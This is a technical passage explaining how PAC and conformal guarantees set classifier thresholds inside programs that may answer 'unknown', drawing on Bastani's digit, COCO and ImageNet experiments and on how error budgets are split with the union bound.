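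The symmetry argument requires only that the n + 1 images are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. This is a weaker assumption than independence, which the binomial count in the PAC proof requires.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Permitting 24 errors gives the right failure rate on average over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one set. The exact distribution of the failure rate over calibration sets is easy to find after a change of scale.

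Give every image a number u, the share of all images that have a larger z. The hardest images have u near 0 and the easiest have u near 1. If z varies continuously, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A threshold placed at an image's z fails on exactly a share u of new images. The program's failure rate is thus the u of the calibration image in position k + 1, which is the (k + 1)th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number has a well-known distribution:

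failure rate ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k), coverage ~ Beta(n − k, k + 1).

The mean failure rate is (k + 1)/(n + 1), the same as in the ranking argument. The formula does not depend on the network or the images, and *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives the same distribution from ranks alone. If ties can occur, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that coverage is at least as good as this distribution implies.

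The PAC rule follows at once. The failure rate exceeds ε exactly when at most k of the n random numbers are ε or smaller. Each of them is that small with probability ε, so

P(failure rate > ε) = P(at most k errors in n draws with error probability ε).

The right-hand side is the sum from step 1 of Bastani's rule, so his rule and the conformal quantile differ only in which feature of the Beta distribution they control. The quantile fixes the mean, but *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail of coverage determines how often an unlucky calibration set occurs. The equation also shows that k cannot be larger, because permitting 17 errors instead of 16 would raise the calibration risk to 5.6%.

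For the conformal quantile with 500 images, the failure rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point across calibration sets. It exceeds 5% for 47% of sets and about 6.7% for one in twenty. With Bastani's k = 16, the failure rate averages 3.4%.

The variance of coverage for the conformal quantile is about ε(1 − ε)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many images. An engineer can also use the distribution of coverage to choose the size of the calibration set. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does this with the inverse of the Beta distribution, a function that standard statistics software provides.

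A calibrated program's measured failure rate on new labelled images varies more than this, because the test images are a random sample too. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the combined distribution, which is beta-binomial. If the conformal quantile is computed from 500 calibration images and the program is tested on another 500, the measured failure rate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so a measured rate of 6.5% would not be a sign that anything is broken.

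### Looser bounds

Other PAC bounds permit fewer errors than the binomial sum, which means a more cautious threshold and a less useful program. This table gives the number of permitted errors for ε = δ = 0.05:

| Rule | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,500 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal quantile | 24 | 49 | 124 | Averaged |
| Binomial sum | 16 | 38 | 106 | PAC |
| Hoeffding's inequality | no threshold | 11 | 63 | PAC |
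| Zero mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | PAC |
| VC bound | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | PAC |

Hoeffding's inequality replaces the binomial sum with a simpler and larger quantity, e^(−2n(ε − k/n)²). Requiring this to be at most δ gives

k/n ≤ ε − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 500 the square root is 0.055, which is more than ε, so even zero errors isn't enough. It takes 600 images to permit k = 0, ten times as many as the binomial sum needs. The inequality is loose here because it uses no information about how rare the errors are. In 500 draws, the number of errors has a standard deviation of 4.9 if the error probability is 5% and 11.2 if it is 50%, and Hoeffding's inequality allows for the larger spread in both cases.

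Vovk's bound in the previous section has the same square root. An engineer with 2,500 images who wants a PAC guarantee at 5% has to calibrate for about 2.5% with that bound, but can calibrate for about 4.3% with the binomial sum. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* gives both versions and calls the one with the square root "simple but somewhat crude". It also mentions a formula better suited to small ε, which would permit about ten errors in 500.

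Classical learning theory often assumes that some setting makes no mistakes, and picks one that makes none on the sample. This matches Bastani's rule with 59 images but is far stricter than necessary with 500, because a perfect record on 500 images is enough to support a failure rate of 0.6%, and the user only asked for 5%. A single image then determines the threshold, so if the classifier gave one wrong label a score of 0.999, or the person labelling the calibration images made one mistake, the program has to decline almost everything. In Bastani's tests, this version returned "unknown" far more often.

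The VC bound is a general result about learning from samples. It depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is and equals 1 for a single threshold. The bound limits the error of every threshold at once, so the form that Park and colleagues state needs about 5,900 images at these settings to permit k = 0. In their ImageNet experiment, 20,000 images were too few for the bound to yield any threshold.

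### From tolerance limits to programs

The binomial rule is much older than neural networks. Suppose a manufacturer tests 59 lamps until they burn out, and the first to fail lasts 900 hours. He can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of such lamps last 900 hours or more. This is a tolerance limit of the kind Wilks studied in the 1940s, and it again takes 59 samples because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. It holds for any distribution of lamp lifetimes, just as Bastani's rule holds for any distribution of scores.

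Vovk applied the idea to conformal prediction in 2012. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, he proved that split conformal prediction meets a PAC guarantee whenever the binomial condition holds, and noted that this follows from classical results on tolerance regions. In 2020, Park and colleagues used learning theory to prove a theorem that they acknowledged is equivalent to Vovk's, and gave an algorithm suited to neural networks.

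The bound in the 2021 paper by Bastani, one of Park's co-authors, improves on the zero-mistake bound he started from. Its condition is the same as in the two earlier papers, though he describes the bound as novel. The new part is its use in programs. A programmer can attach a requirement to any comparison between a score and a threshold, and leave the threshold blank for the rule to fill in.

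## Dividing the allowed error among the parts of a program

The threshold rule covers a single call to a classifier, but most programs make several. Bastani gives each call its own error level so that the levels sum to at most the ε the user requested.

His running example reads a list of up to three digits and one further digit, the bound. It adds up the digits in the list that are at least as large as the bound:

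```
numbers = map(read_digit, images)
kept    = filter(read_digit(bound_image) ≤ number, numbers)
total   = sum(kept)
```

If the list shows 3, 5 and 8 and the bound is 4, the true output is 13. As before, the tolerance is 6 and ε is 0.05.

### Why the errors need not be independent

The method depends on the union bound. In the form that Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, give for arbitrary events,

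P(E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₙ) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(Eₙ).

Here each E is one way for the program to go wrong, such as misreading the second digit.

In the earlier example of summing three digits, if the classifier misreads the digit in each position on 8 lists in 1,000, the 24 misreadings make the sum wrong on at most 24 lists, and on fewer if two fall on the same list. This limit holds whether or not the errors are independent.

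It also does not matter that some calls run only on selected images. Suppose a filter passes mostly difficult photographs to a second classifier, which makes errors on them much more often than on photographs in general. If an engineer calibrated this classifier to an error level of 1% on unselected photographs, the call can still be counted as 1% in the program's total error, because the photographs that the classifier both receives and gets wrong are among those it would get wrong if it received every photograph.

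Barthe and colleagues used the union bound to create rules for proving properties of programs that make random choices. Every statement in their system includes an upper limit on the probability that the statement is false after the program runs. When one command follows another, their limits add up. For an "if … else", the larger of the two branches' limits is enough, because only one branch runs. The limit for a loop is the limit for one pass times the maximum number of passes.

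### Counting the calls

To apply this to the example, we write out the loops for a list of three digits. The `map` reads the three digits. The `filter` tests each of the three resulting numbers, and each test reads the bound and makes a comparison. So the three components (reading a listed digit, reading the bound and comparing) each run three times.

If component i runs nᵢ times and has error level εᵢ, the union bound limits the program's failure rate to the sum of all nᵢεᵢ. The levels therefore have to satisfy

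n₁ε₁ + n₂ε₂ + n₃ε₃ ≤ ε.

With an equal split, 9εᵢ = 0.05, so each component gets 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. Bastani's paper omits the factor ε and gives 1/9, which would let every call fail on 11% of inputs.

The allowed error also doesn't need to be split among nine calls. All three readings of the bound use the same image, and a trained classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so the three readings are either all right or all wrong. Counting the bound once leaves seven calls, each with an allowed error of about 0.0071.

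### How "unknown" and small errors pass through the code

In Bastani's programs, every operation, like the sum, returns "unknown" if any of its inputs is "unknown". One undecided comparison therefore makes the filter's result unknown, because the program can't determine whether the digit belongs in the sum. If the program returns an answer, every call it used also returned one, and the answer can be wrong only if at least one of those calls was wrong.

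This is easy to reason about but discards information. If a digit could be either a 7 or a 9, it still exceeds a bound of 4, and the sum can take only two values. Ramalingam and colleagues keep such information by passing sets of possible values through the code.

Abstentions accumulate much as errors do. If each of nine calls abstains 2% of the time, independently of the others, the program returns "unknown" on about 17% of lists.

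The tolerance of 6 has to be traced back through the program as well. If each of three numbers is off by at most e, their sum is off by at most 3e, and it reaches 3e only when all three errors are as large as possible and in the same direction. A tolerance of 6 on the sum therefore allows 2 on each listed digit. (Bastani's text attributes the factor of three to the `map`, but by his own rule a `map` treats each element separately and leaves its tolerance unchanged. The factor comes from the sum.)

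With a tolerance of 2, reading a 7 as a 9 no longer counts as an error in calibration, though reading it as a 1 still does. Because fewer misreadings count as errors, the rule can set a lower threshold, and the program answers more often.

### Why a comparison needs its own threshold

A comparison can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the list again shows 3, 5 and 8, but now the bound is 8, so the true output is 8. If the classifier reads the bound as 9, its error is 1, which is within a tolerance of 2. But the filter then drops the 8 and the program returns 0, an error of 8, which exceeds the tolerance of 6.

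One could avoid this without any calibration by having the program decline every comparison that errors of up to 2 on each side could reverse. This is far too cautious for digits, because the program would decline 64 of the 100 possible pairs even if the classifier hardly ever misread a digit.

Bastani instead treats "≤" between predicted numbers as a component with its own score, threshold and error level, and it may return "unknown". Suppose, for example, that the score is the gap between the two numbers. The calibration examples are then pairs of images with known digits. Whenever the predicted numbers compare differently from the true ones, the threshold would have to exceed the gap to suppress the mistake. If nearly all wrong comparisons have a gap of one, the program can answer whenever the gap is wider. If the classifier is accurate enough, the program can answer even when the gap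 is small.

Here, the comparison's error level already covers a misread bound, since the bound affects the output only through the comparisons. If all the comparisons are correct and every listed digit is within 2, the sum is within 6, however badly the classifier read the bound. The allowed error would then need to be divided among only six calls, at about 0.0083 each. The calibration pairs would have to resemble the pairs that occur in use, including how often the two digits are close.

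### Finding the program and dividing the error

Bastani's algorithm also writes the program. It starts from examples of inputs with the outputs the user wants and works in four steps.

1. Search for code that gives the right output on the examples when every component returns the true label. The network's mistakes play no part yet, so a misread digit cannot make the algorithm reject the right code.
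2. Count how often each component runs.
3. On one half of the calibration data, try several divisions of ε. For each one, set the thresholds with the rule and measure how often the program returns "unknown". Keep the division with the lowest abstention rate.
4. Discard those thresholds and set new ones on the other half of the data, using the division just chosen.

The guarantee covers only the last two steps. If the examples in step 1 also fit code the user did not intend, the algorithm may return that code with a valid guarantee.

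Any division that satisfies the inequality is safe, but some give a more useful program. A component that gives high scores to many of its mistakes benefits from a larger share of ε, because a strict threshold would also suppress many of its correct labels. A component that is rarely wrong needs only a small share. Bastani tries weights of 1, 3 and 5 for each component. With three components, this makes 27 combinations but only 25 different divisions, because the three combinations with equal weights give the same division.

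The table shows what the weights 1, 3 and 5 would mean in the running example. It assumes 2,500 calibration examples (the size of each half in Bastani's digit tests) and a calibration risk of 0.05 shared equally among the three thresholds.

| Weight | Error level per call | Calibration errors permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0019 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0056 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.0093 | 13 |

Dividing the allowed error equally permits six errors per component. Bastani's better digit classifier makes about 20 mistakes on 2,500 images. If we ignore the tolerance, its threshold would have to suppress all 20 at weight 1, about 14 at weight 3 and about 7 at weight 5. Used alone, with the full allowed error of 0.05, the same classifier would never have to decline to answer.

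*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the same scheme to answering questions with text. One model retrieves a set of passages that may be relevant, and a language model returns a set of answers for each. The combined set contains a right answer if the retrieved passages include the relevant one and the language model's set for that passage includes a right answer, so the two error levels add up to the level for the whole system. The language model can be calibrated on relevant passages alone, because the retriever's error level already covers retrieval failures.

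Li and colleagues choose the division with Bayesian optimization instead of a fixed list of weights. The search uses a model of its earlier trials to decide which division to try next. They run it on 300 questions and set the final thresholds on another 300. Their sets were 16.2% smaller on average than those from a version of the method with a part removed.

### Why the two halves must be separate

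Suppose an engineer used all the data for both steps, trying 25 divisions and keeping the thresholds from the one that made the program abstain least. For any one division fixed in advance, the thresholds are too low with probability at most δ. But thresholds that are too low make a program abstain less, so she is more likely to pick a division for which the calibration images happened to give such thresholds.

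With separate halves, the second half has no influence on the choice of division, so the error levels can be treated as fixed in advance and the proof of the threshold rule applies unchanged. The engineer could try a million divisions on the first half, or pick one by intuition, without weakening the guarantee.

She could instead keep the data together and reduce δ to allow for all 25 attempts. In the running example, each threshold would then get a calibration risk of 0.05/75, and at an error level of 0.0056 the rule would permit 12 errors in 5,000 images. This is the same rate as the 6 in 2,500 permitted with splitting, so the two methods work equally well for 25 attempts, but splitting is better for a longer search.

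The search leaves fewer images for calibration. An engineer who chose the equal division from the start could use all 5,000 images for calibration, and the rule would permit 16 errors, or 0.32% instead of 0.24%. The search helps only if it finds a division good enough to make up for the stricter limit.

### When the length of the list is not known

The count of nine calls assumes that no list has more than three digits. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018), which builds on the logic of Barthe and colleagues, notes that the original logic can handle a loop only if the number of passes has a fixed limit. A program that processes each object that a detector finds in a street photograph has no obvious such limit.

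Bastani learns a limit N on list length from data, allots half of ε to lists longer than N, and divides the other half among the calls on lists of up to N. The threshold rule can supply N, with z as the length of a list. The limit is one more learned quantity, so the running example now has four that could be wrong, and each gets a calibration risk of 0.0125. With 500 example lists and an error level of 0.025, the rule permits four lists to exceed the limit, so N is the length of the fifth-longest list.

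This leaves little allowed error for each call. Even if N turns out to be 3, only 0.025 is divided among the nine calls, or about 0.0028 each. With 2,500 calibration examples, each component is then permitted one error instead of six.

When long lists are rare, the program can instead count the items as it goes and return "unknown" for any list longer than a limit the engineer has chosen. Those lists then cannot cause failures, so all of ε remains for the calls, but the program abstains more often.

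Long lists are a problem even if their length is fixed. A list of N digits needs 3N calls, so an equal division gives each call an allowance of 0.05/(3N). With 2,500 examples, the rule permits six errors per component for lists of three, two for lists of five and none for lists of ten. For lists of eleven or more, no threshold qualifies and the program always returns "unknown". The number of images needed for any threshold to qualify grows in proportion to the length of the list. A program that counts people in a crowd would need either a very large calibration set or a different way of accounting for errors.

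### How much the union bound wastes

When errors are independent, the union bound is only slightly higher than the actual probability of an error, as with the sum of three digits. If nine calls each fail with probability 0.05/9, the chance of at least one error is 4.9%, and at ε = 0.05 it stays about that close to 5% for any number of calls.

The waste is much larger when errors coincide. In the extreme case, all nine calls fail on the same lists, and the program fails on only 0.56% of them. Each call could then have been allowed the full 0.05 error. Real programs are somewhere in between, and blurred photographs or untidy handwriting will increase the waste by making several calls fail together.

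The union bound also counts errors that do no harm. The program may misread a digit that it drops anyway for being below its cutoff, or misread one digit but return "unknown" because of another. Two errors in a sum may cancel. The number of calls isn't enough to identify these cases, because they depend on the values the program handles.

But part of the slack comes from calibration. With six errors permitted in 2,500 calibration images, a component's failure rate averages about 0.28% over calibration sets, half of its 0.56% allowance. Nine calls at that rate add up to 2.5%, so a program with a 5% guarantee would fail on at most about 2.5% of lists on average, even if no two errors fell on the same list. More calibration images would remove much of this slack, but not the slack from errors that coincide.

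Calibrating the whole program at once avoids the union bound. Because "unknown" passes through every operation, raising a threshold can turn an answer into "unknown" but cannot cause a new failure, which is the property the threshold rule relies on. An engineer could use the first half of the data to decide how the thresholds rise together as a single parameter increases. For each list in the second half, z would be the lowest value of that parameter at which the program does not fail, and the rule would apply with the full ε = 0.05.

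The 2,500 digits in the second half would make 625 lists of three, each with a bound, and the rule would permit at least 21 of them to fail, or about 3.4%. Longer lists would lower this share only because each would use more images. Calibrating on whole lists therefore makes better use of the allowed error than calibrating the calls one by one. However, the calibration lists have to resemble the lists in use, both in length and in which digits occur together, and a new program needs a new calibration. Thresholds for single calls require only labelled images, and any program that can tolerate their error levels can reuse them.

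### Whether δ must be divided too

Early in his paper, Bastani divides both ε and δ by the number of calls. Dividing δ is safe but unnecessary when the calls share a threshold. For example, a program might add three digits using one classifier and one threshold. An unlucky calibration set can put that threshold too low, but if it doesn't, all three calls meet their error level. The program therefore needs an error level of ε/3 for each call but can use the full δ for the threshold.

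Bastani's general algorithm divides δ by the number of holes to be filled, since each hole is a separate threshold that the data determine. The running example has three, so each gets δ/3. All three can use the same calibration images, because the union bound holds whether or not unlucky thresholds tend to occur together, just as it does for misread digits.

Dividing by the wrong number has less effect for δ than for ε. With 2,500 images and an error level of 0.0056, the rule permits seven errors if δ stays at 0.05, six if the engineer divides δ by three, and four if she divides it by nine.

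## How tight the guarantee is for programs that may decline to answer

A guarantee is tight if the program uses most of its allowed error and rarely returns "unknown" unnecessarily. Bastani checked this with the abstention rate and the failure rate, the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer. His digit programs were allowed to fail on 5% of lists, but on average they failed on 0.8% and returned "unknown" on 1.6%. His programs for photographs, which use an object detector, were much less useful, returning "unknown" on 29% of images on average even though they were allowed to fail on 20%.

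### Twenty digit programs

The digit programs perform five tasks on lists of up to three MNIST digits: adding them, finding the largest, adding only those no greater than a bound, counting those no greater than a bound, and finding the largest of the first few. For each task, Bastani's algorithm received five example lists with the desired outputs and returned the simplest program that fitted them. Both ε and δ were 0.05. The experiment used 2,500 images to divide the allowed error, 2,500 to set the thresholds, and the remaining 5,000 for testing.

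The five tasks were repeated in four versions of the programming language. The "int" version treats digits as whole numbers and uses the classifier that is right on 99.2% of images. The "float" version adds readings as real numbers, with an error tolerance of 6 on the output. In the "flip" version, some images are flipped, and a second network detects which ones with 99.6% accuracy. The "fast" version uses a simpler classifier that is right on 98.5% of images.

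The table gives the averages over the five tasks. "Equal division" gives every component the same share of the allowed error instead of searching for a better division. "Zero mistakes" permits no errors on the calibration images.

| Version | Abstention: search | Abstention: equal division | Abstention: zero mistakes | Failure: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Int | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.192 | 0.010 |
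| Float | 0.000 | 0.401 | 0.435 | 0.002 |
| Flip | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.007 |
| Fast | 0.036 | 0.076 | 0.784 | 0.013 |
| All | 0.016 | 0.134 | 0.415 | 0.008 |

No program came close to the permitted 5%. The highest failure rate was 2.6%, for adding digits with the fast classifier.

The search lowered average abstention across the twenty programs from 13.4% to 1.6%, but most of that drop came from the two float programs that filter digits by a bound. These two returned "unknown" on every list with equal division and never did with the search. On the other eighteen programs, the search lowered average abstention from 3.8% to 1.8%, a smaller but still useful reduction.

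A program can jump from never answering to always answering if the scores barely separate right comparisons from wrong ones. The threshold must then exceed either none of the scores or nearly all of them, depending on how many errors the rule permits. For a program like the previous section's running example, equal division permits six errors in 2,500 for each component, while the most uneven division in the search permits 18 for the favoured component. Between 7 and 18 errors in the comparisons could therefore explain the result.

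The search can also slightly increase abstention. For the largest of the first few digits in the flip version, abstention was 6.3% with the search and 4.6% without it. Equal division is one of the options the search tries, so the chosen division must have looked at least as good on the first 2,500 images, but it did worse on new images.

Where the search makes the program abstain less, it also makes the program fail more often. When the fast version adds the digits up to a bound, the search reduces abstention from 12.7% to 3.9% but raises the failure rate from 0.5% to 2.3%. That increase is reasonable for a user who has already accepted a failure rate of 5%.

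The counting programs never failed in any version, but this may mean little. Under the definition printed with the results, an answer fails if it is off by more than the tolerance of 6, and a count from a list of three cannot be off by more than 3. Bastani must have judged the integer sums more strictly, because the int and float versions both added every list without declining, yet the int sums failed on 1.8% of lists and the float sums on 0.1%.

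### Why one classifier never declines and the other must

A program that adds three digits calls its classifier three times, so each call may err on 0.05/3 of images, or one in 60. That is about 42 errors in 2,500 calibration digits. The threshold rule permits only 30 to allow for an unlucky calibration set, or 28 if δ is also divided by three.

The better classifier misreads about 20 digits in 2,500. This is below the limit of 28, so the rule doesn't suppress any labels, and the program answers on every list. The fast classifier misreads about 38, so its threshold has to remove ten of these mistakes, and the program returned "unknown" on 3.3% of lists.

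If the declined digits are spread independently over full lists, 3.3% of lists corresponds to about 1.1% of digits, or 28 in 2,500. To remove ten mistakes, the program therefore also declined about 18 correct readings. With a score that ranked every mistake below every correct reading, it would have declined only about 1.2% of lists.

Researchers call this kind of prediction selective classification, and they compare real classifiers with an ideal one that declines its least reliable answers first. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves that three quantities together limit how far accuracy falls below this ideal at any given share of answered inputs: the ambiguity of the images, the classifier's distance from the best possible predictions, and the errors in how its scores rank the images. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) adds that rescaling the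 scores cannot reduce this shortfall unless it changes the order of the images. For the fast digit program, a rescaling that keeps the order would change the threshold's value but not which digits fall below it.

With unlimited calibration images, the fast classifier would never need to decline when adding three digits, because its error rate of 1.5% per digit is below the permitted one in 60 (1.67%). But showing with 95% confidence that an observed error rate of 1.5% is low enough takes about 16,000 images, and the whole MNIST test set has 10,000.

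In the flip version, even the better classifier sometimes has to decline. If the program calls both networks once for each digit, a list of three takes six calls, each with an allowed error rate of 1 in 120. With δ divided between the two thresholds, the rule allows each network 11 errors. The network that detects flipped images makes about ten, so it needs no threshold, but the digit classifier makes 20, which is now too many. The program declined 1.6% of lists with equal division and 1.5% with the search.

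Under the zero-mistake rule, the summing program declined 17.7% of lists with the better classifier and 70.6% with the fast one. By the same conversion as before, this means rejecting about 6% and 34% of individual digits, although the classifiers misclassified only 0.8% and 1.5%. The float versions of the sum and the maximum, however, answered on every list even under this rule, which implies that no calibration digit was wrong by more than its tolerance.

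### Where the unused error goes

The int program for adding digits was allowed to fail on 5% of lists and failed on 1.8%. The fast program failed on 2.6%. The calculation below separates the reasons for the gap between the allowed and actual failure rates, using the stricter limit of 28 errors.

| | Better classifier | Fast classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate the user allows | 5.0% | 5.0% |
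| What the rule permits on the calibration digits, times three | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Misreadings that remain, times three | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Measured failure rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |

The drop from 5.0% to 3.4% comes from the finite calibration set, so it is the same for both classifiers and would shrink with more images.

The better classifier then leaves another percentage point of the allowed error unused because it is more accurate than the user requires. This slack does no harm. A threshold can only remove answers, so the program has no good use for the spare error. An engineer could use it to justify a longer list or a network that needs less compute, or could promise the user a lower ε.

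If errors are independent, the union bound raises the figure only from 2.38% to 2.4%. Chance could explain the remaining difference from the measured rate. If the 5,000 test images make about 1,670 lists of three, a failure rate of 2.4% has a standard error of nearly 0.4 percentage points. Lists with fewer than three digits would also lower the rate.

The union bound is much looser for finding the largest digit. The int program for this task uses the same classifier, makes the same three calls and also never declines to answer, but it failed on only 0.8% of lists. If a list contains an 8, misreading a 3 as a 5 changes the sum but not the maximum, and the union bound still counts the misreading as a failure.

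### Programs that use an object detector

For photographs from COCO, Bastani set both ε and δ to 0.2. Even with these loose settings, the programs returned "unknown" on an average of 29.0% of images and failed on 6.1%.

The failure rate understates how often an answer is wrong, because its total includes the unanswered images. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses the standard measure, the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted inputs only:

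error among answers = failure rate / (1 − abstention rate).

Across all the detector programs, about 8.6% of the answers were wrong (0.061/0.710). For the program that decides whether a photograph contains a person, the figure was about 13%. Dividing by the share of inputs answered makes almost no difference for digits, because those programs nearly always answer.

The guarantee is also weaker when errors are counted as a share of the answers given. If a program may be wrong on up to 20% of all images and answers on 71% of them, up to 28% of its answers may be wrong.

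The worst case, a program that finds people near a car, returned "unknown" on 90.1% of images. Because it answered on only 9.9%, it would have met its 20% failure limit even if every answer had been wrong, which means the guarantee gives no information about whether the program's answers are correct.

The task is hard because the program has to find the people and cars and work out which of them are close together. A single detector call for one category could use the full allowance of 0.2, and with 1,000 calibration images the rule would permit 188 wrong lists of detections. If the program needs a list of people and a list of cars, and each gets half the allowance and half of δ, the limit falls to 87 per list. The program also has to reserve some of the allowance for comparing distances.

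Testing is also less informative when a program rarely answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality only to the answered inputs, so it recommends evaluating programs at moderate abstention rates. In the COCO test, the program for people near a car answered on about 149 of the 1,503 photographs. At 95% confidence, the inequality gives the error rate among those answers to within 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if the program had answered on all 1,503.

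Some methods directly limit the error rate among answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes one that Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2017 for a single neural network. It rejects low-scoring inputs so that, with high probability, the error rate on the rest is below a chosen level. This guarantee would be more useful to a user of the program for people near a car, but error rates among answers are harder to combine across several calls than failure rates over all inputs, which can simply be added. If one component answers only on easy images, its error rate on those images is a poor guide to its error rate on the images the whole program answers.

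### Finding categories in ImageNet

In his ImageNet study, Bastani calibrated the network ResNet-152 to find broad categories such as cars, cats and dogs. These programs report whether an image belongs to the category and never return "unknown". The conditional guarantee limits how many of the category's images they may miss, so it sets a target of 1 − ε for recall, the share of those images that they report. Bastani plots both recall and precision, but the guarantee does not cover precision, the share of reported images that belong to the category.

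The threshold rule determines how far recall should exceed its target. With ε = δ = 0.05 and the 525 calibration images available for "car", the rule permits 17 misses. Recall would then average 96.6% over many calibration sets, compared with a target of 95%.

Smaller categories have a wider margin. ImageNet has five categories of domestic cat, so an engineer who sets aside 25 images per category has 125 cat images. The rule permits two misses among them, and average recall rises to 97.6%. To exceed the required recall, the program has to accept images with lower scores, and more of these will be foxes or cushions. The third-hardest cat image in the calibration set determines the threshold, so the threshold varies more between calibration sets than the one for cars, which depends on the 18th-hardest image.

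Precision also depends on how common the category is. Suppose a program finds 97% of the images it is looking for and wrongly reports 1% of all others. In ImageNet, 118 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so about 12% of images in a balanced sample show a dog, and roughly 93% of the images reported as dogs would be correct. Domestic cats make up only 0.5% of the sample, so with the same error rates, about a third of the images reported as cats would be correct.

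### Running a fast network before a slow one

The fast digit classifier runs about four times as fast as the slower, better one and leaves 3.3% of the lists without a sum. An engineer could send just those lists to the slower classifier. The combined program would still run about 3.5 times as fast as the slower classifier alone and would leave few lists unanswered. Its allowed error would have to cover the mistakes of both classifiers.

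Bastani built a program of this kind for ImageNet from ResNet-152 and AlexNet, an older network that needs much less computation. The program cut the time needed to find dogs from 82.6 minutes to 13.8. AlexNet can filter out most of the images that obviously show something else, so ResNet-152 only has to run on the rest. If running ResNet-152 on every image takes 82.6 minutes, the faster program can have run it on at most a sixth of them. In a balanced sample, 12% of images show dogs and should reach ResNet-152 anyway, so little more time could be saved.

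The guarantee limits how many dogs the shortcut may miss. It does not limit false alarms or running time, and the time saved depends on how many images AlexNet can rule out. If AlexNet gives a dog a very low score, the program misses it, even if ResNet-152 would have given it a high score. AlexNet's threshold is therefore set by the same rule as before, using its scores on calibration images of dogs. If each network may miss 2.5% of dogs, the union bound limits the combined misses to 5%.

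One can also calibrate the fast network against the slow one, requiring AlexNet to forward nearly every image that ResNet-152 would report as a dog. This needs no human labels, because ResNet-152 can supply the reference answers overnight, but it protects the user only from AlexNet's mistakes, not from ResNet-152's.

Early rejection is older than deep learning. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) mentions the Viola-Jones face detector, which uses simple classifiers to discard regions without a face before more complex ones process the rest. Newer systems usually accept a small model's answer if its highest score exceeds a threshold and otherwise call a large model.

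*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) examines when such a combination is at least as accurate as the large model. The combination and the large model give identical answers on every image that the small model passes on, so any difference comes from the images that the small model answers itself. If the small model is at least as accurate as the large one on those images, the combination is at least as accurate on average. This is a weaker guarantee than a limit on missed dogs, because a program could miss more dogs and make up for it with fewer mistakes about other animals.

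*Fast yet Safe* (2024) adds a statistical guarantee to a single early-exit network, which can return a prediction from a middle layer when its confidence passes a threshold. Calibration images determine the threshold, and always running to the last layer is the safe setting. On ImageNet, the paper tests calibration sets of 100 and 1,000 images with error levels of 0.01 and 0.05, controlling the error either on average over calibration sets or with high probability. The measured error stayed within its limit in every case, and the networks still stopped substantially earlier. So the savings in the dog program do not depend on using AlexNet and ResNet-152 in particular, or on having thousands of labelled images.

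### What newer networks would change

While a classifier makes more mistakes than the rule permits, the threshold makes the program abstain often enough to keep the failure rate near the permitted level, so improving the classifier lets the program answer more often. Once the classifier meets the limit by itself, the program never abstains, and any further improvement lowers the failure rate.

The int program for adding digits has already reached that point. With a classifier that is right on 99.8% of digits, its failure rate would fall from 1.8% to about 0.6%, but nothing else would change for its users. The fast version would stop declining once its classifier reached an accuracy of 98.9%, which is 28 mistakes in 2,500 instead of the current 38.

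The detector programs could improve the most with a newer detector. Their abstention rates come from a detector of 2021 or earlier, and would fall if a newer one gave more complete lists or ranked its doubtful lists lower. The 90.1% rate for people near a car therefore does not show a limit of the method. Even with a better detector, the rule would still permit 188 errors in 1,000 for a single list and 87 in 1,000 for each of two lists.

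For ImageNet, it is hard to say how much has changed. The paper gives ResNet-152 an accuracy of about 88%, which is higher than the 86.2% that Hekler and colleagues measured for the much newer ConvNeXt. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing; one may accept broader categories, for example. Running times would certainly be different on current hardware, but the ratio between a small network's time and a large one's matters more than the absolute times.

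Long lists remain a problem for any classifier. *CTSketch* (2025) describes a way to train neural networks inside programs, which can then add over a thousand handwritten digits with high accuracy. Guaranteeing such a sum with the union bound at ε = δ = 0.05 would require each of a thousand readings to err on at most one image in 20,000. The engineer would need about 60,000 calibration digits before any threshold qualified, even if the classifier never made a mistake.

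The 2021 experiments appear to have no published replication. *PAC Synthesis of Machine Learning Programs*, a version of the work written for a NeurIPS workshop, presents the same study. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (2026) notes that research on generating programs with neural components usually aims for the highest accuracy or F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Those scores can't be compared with an abstention rate at a fixed ε.

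A replication could also test δ by redrawing the calibration set many times and counting how often the resulting program exceeds its error level. A single split of the images into calibration and test sets cannot test δ. The digit programs that never decline would be a poor choice because their failure rate is well below 5% whichever images are drawn. The fast programs and the detector programs, where the threshold has some effect, would be more informative.

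## Programs that return a set of possible answers

Suppose the first two digits in a list are clearly 3 and 5 and the last is either 7 or 9. Bastani's program would return "unknown" for the sum, whereas the method of Ramalingam and colleagues returns a range of possible values. It has three steps:

1. Turn each network into one that returns a prediction set, with a threshold chosen from calibration images.
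2. Describe each prediction set in a compact form, such as an interval of numbers or a set of categories.
3. Run the program on these descriptions instead of on single values. This is abstract interpretation.

### Running a program on intervals

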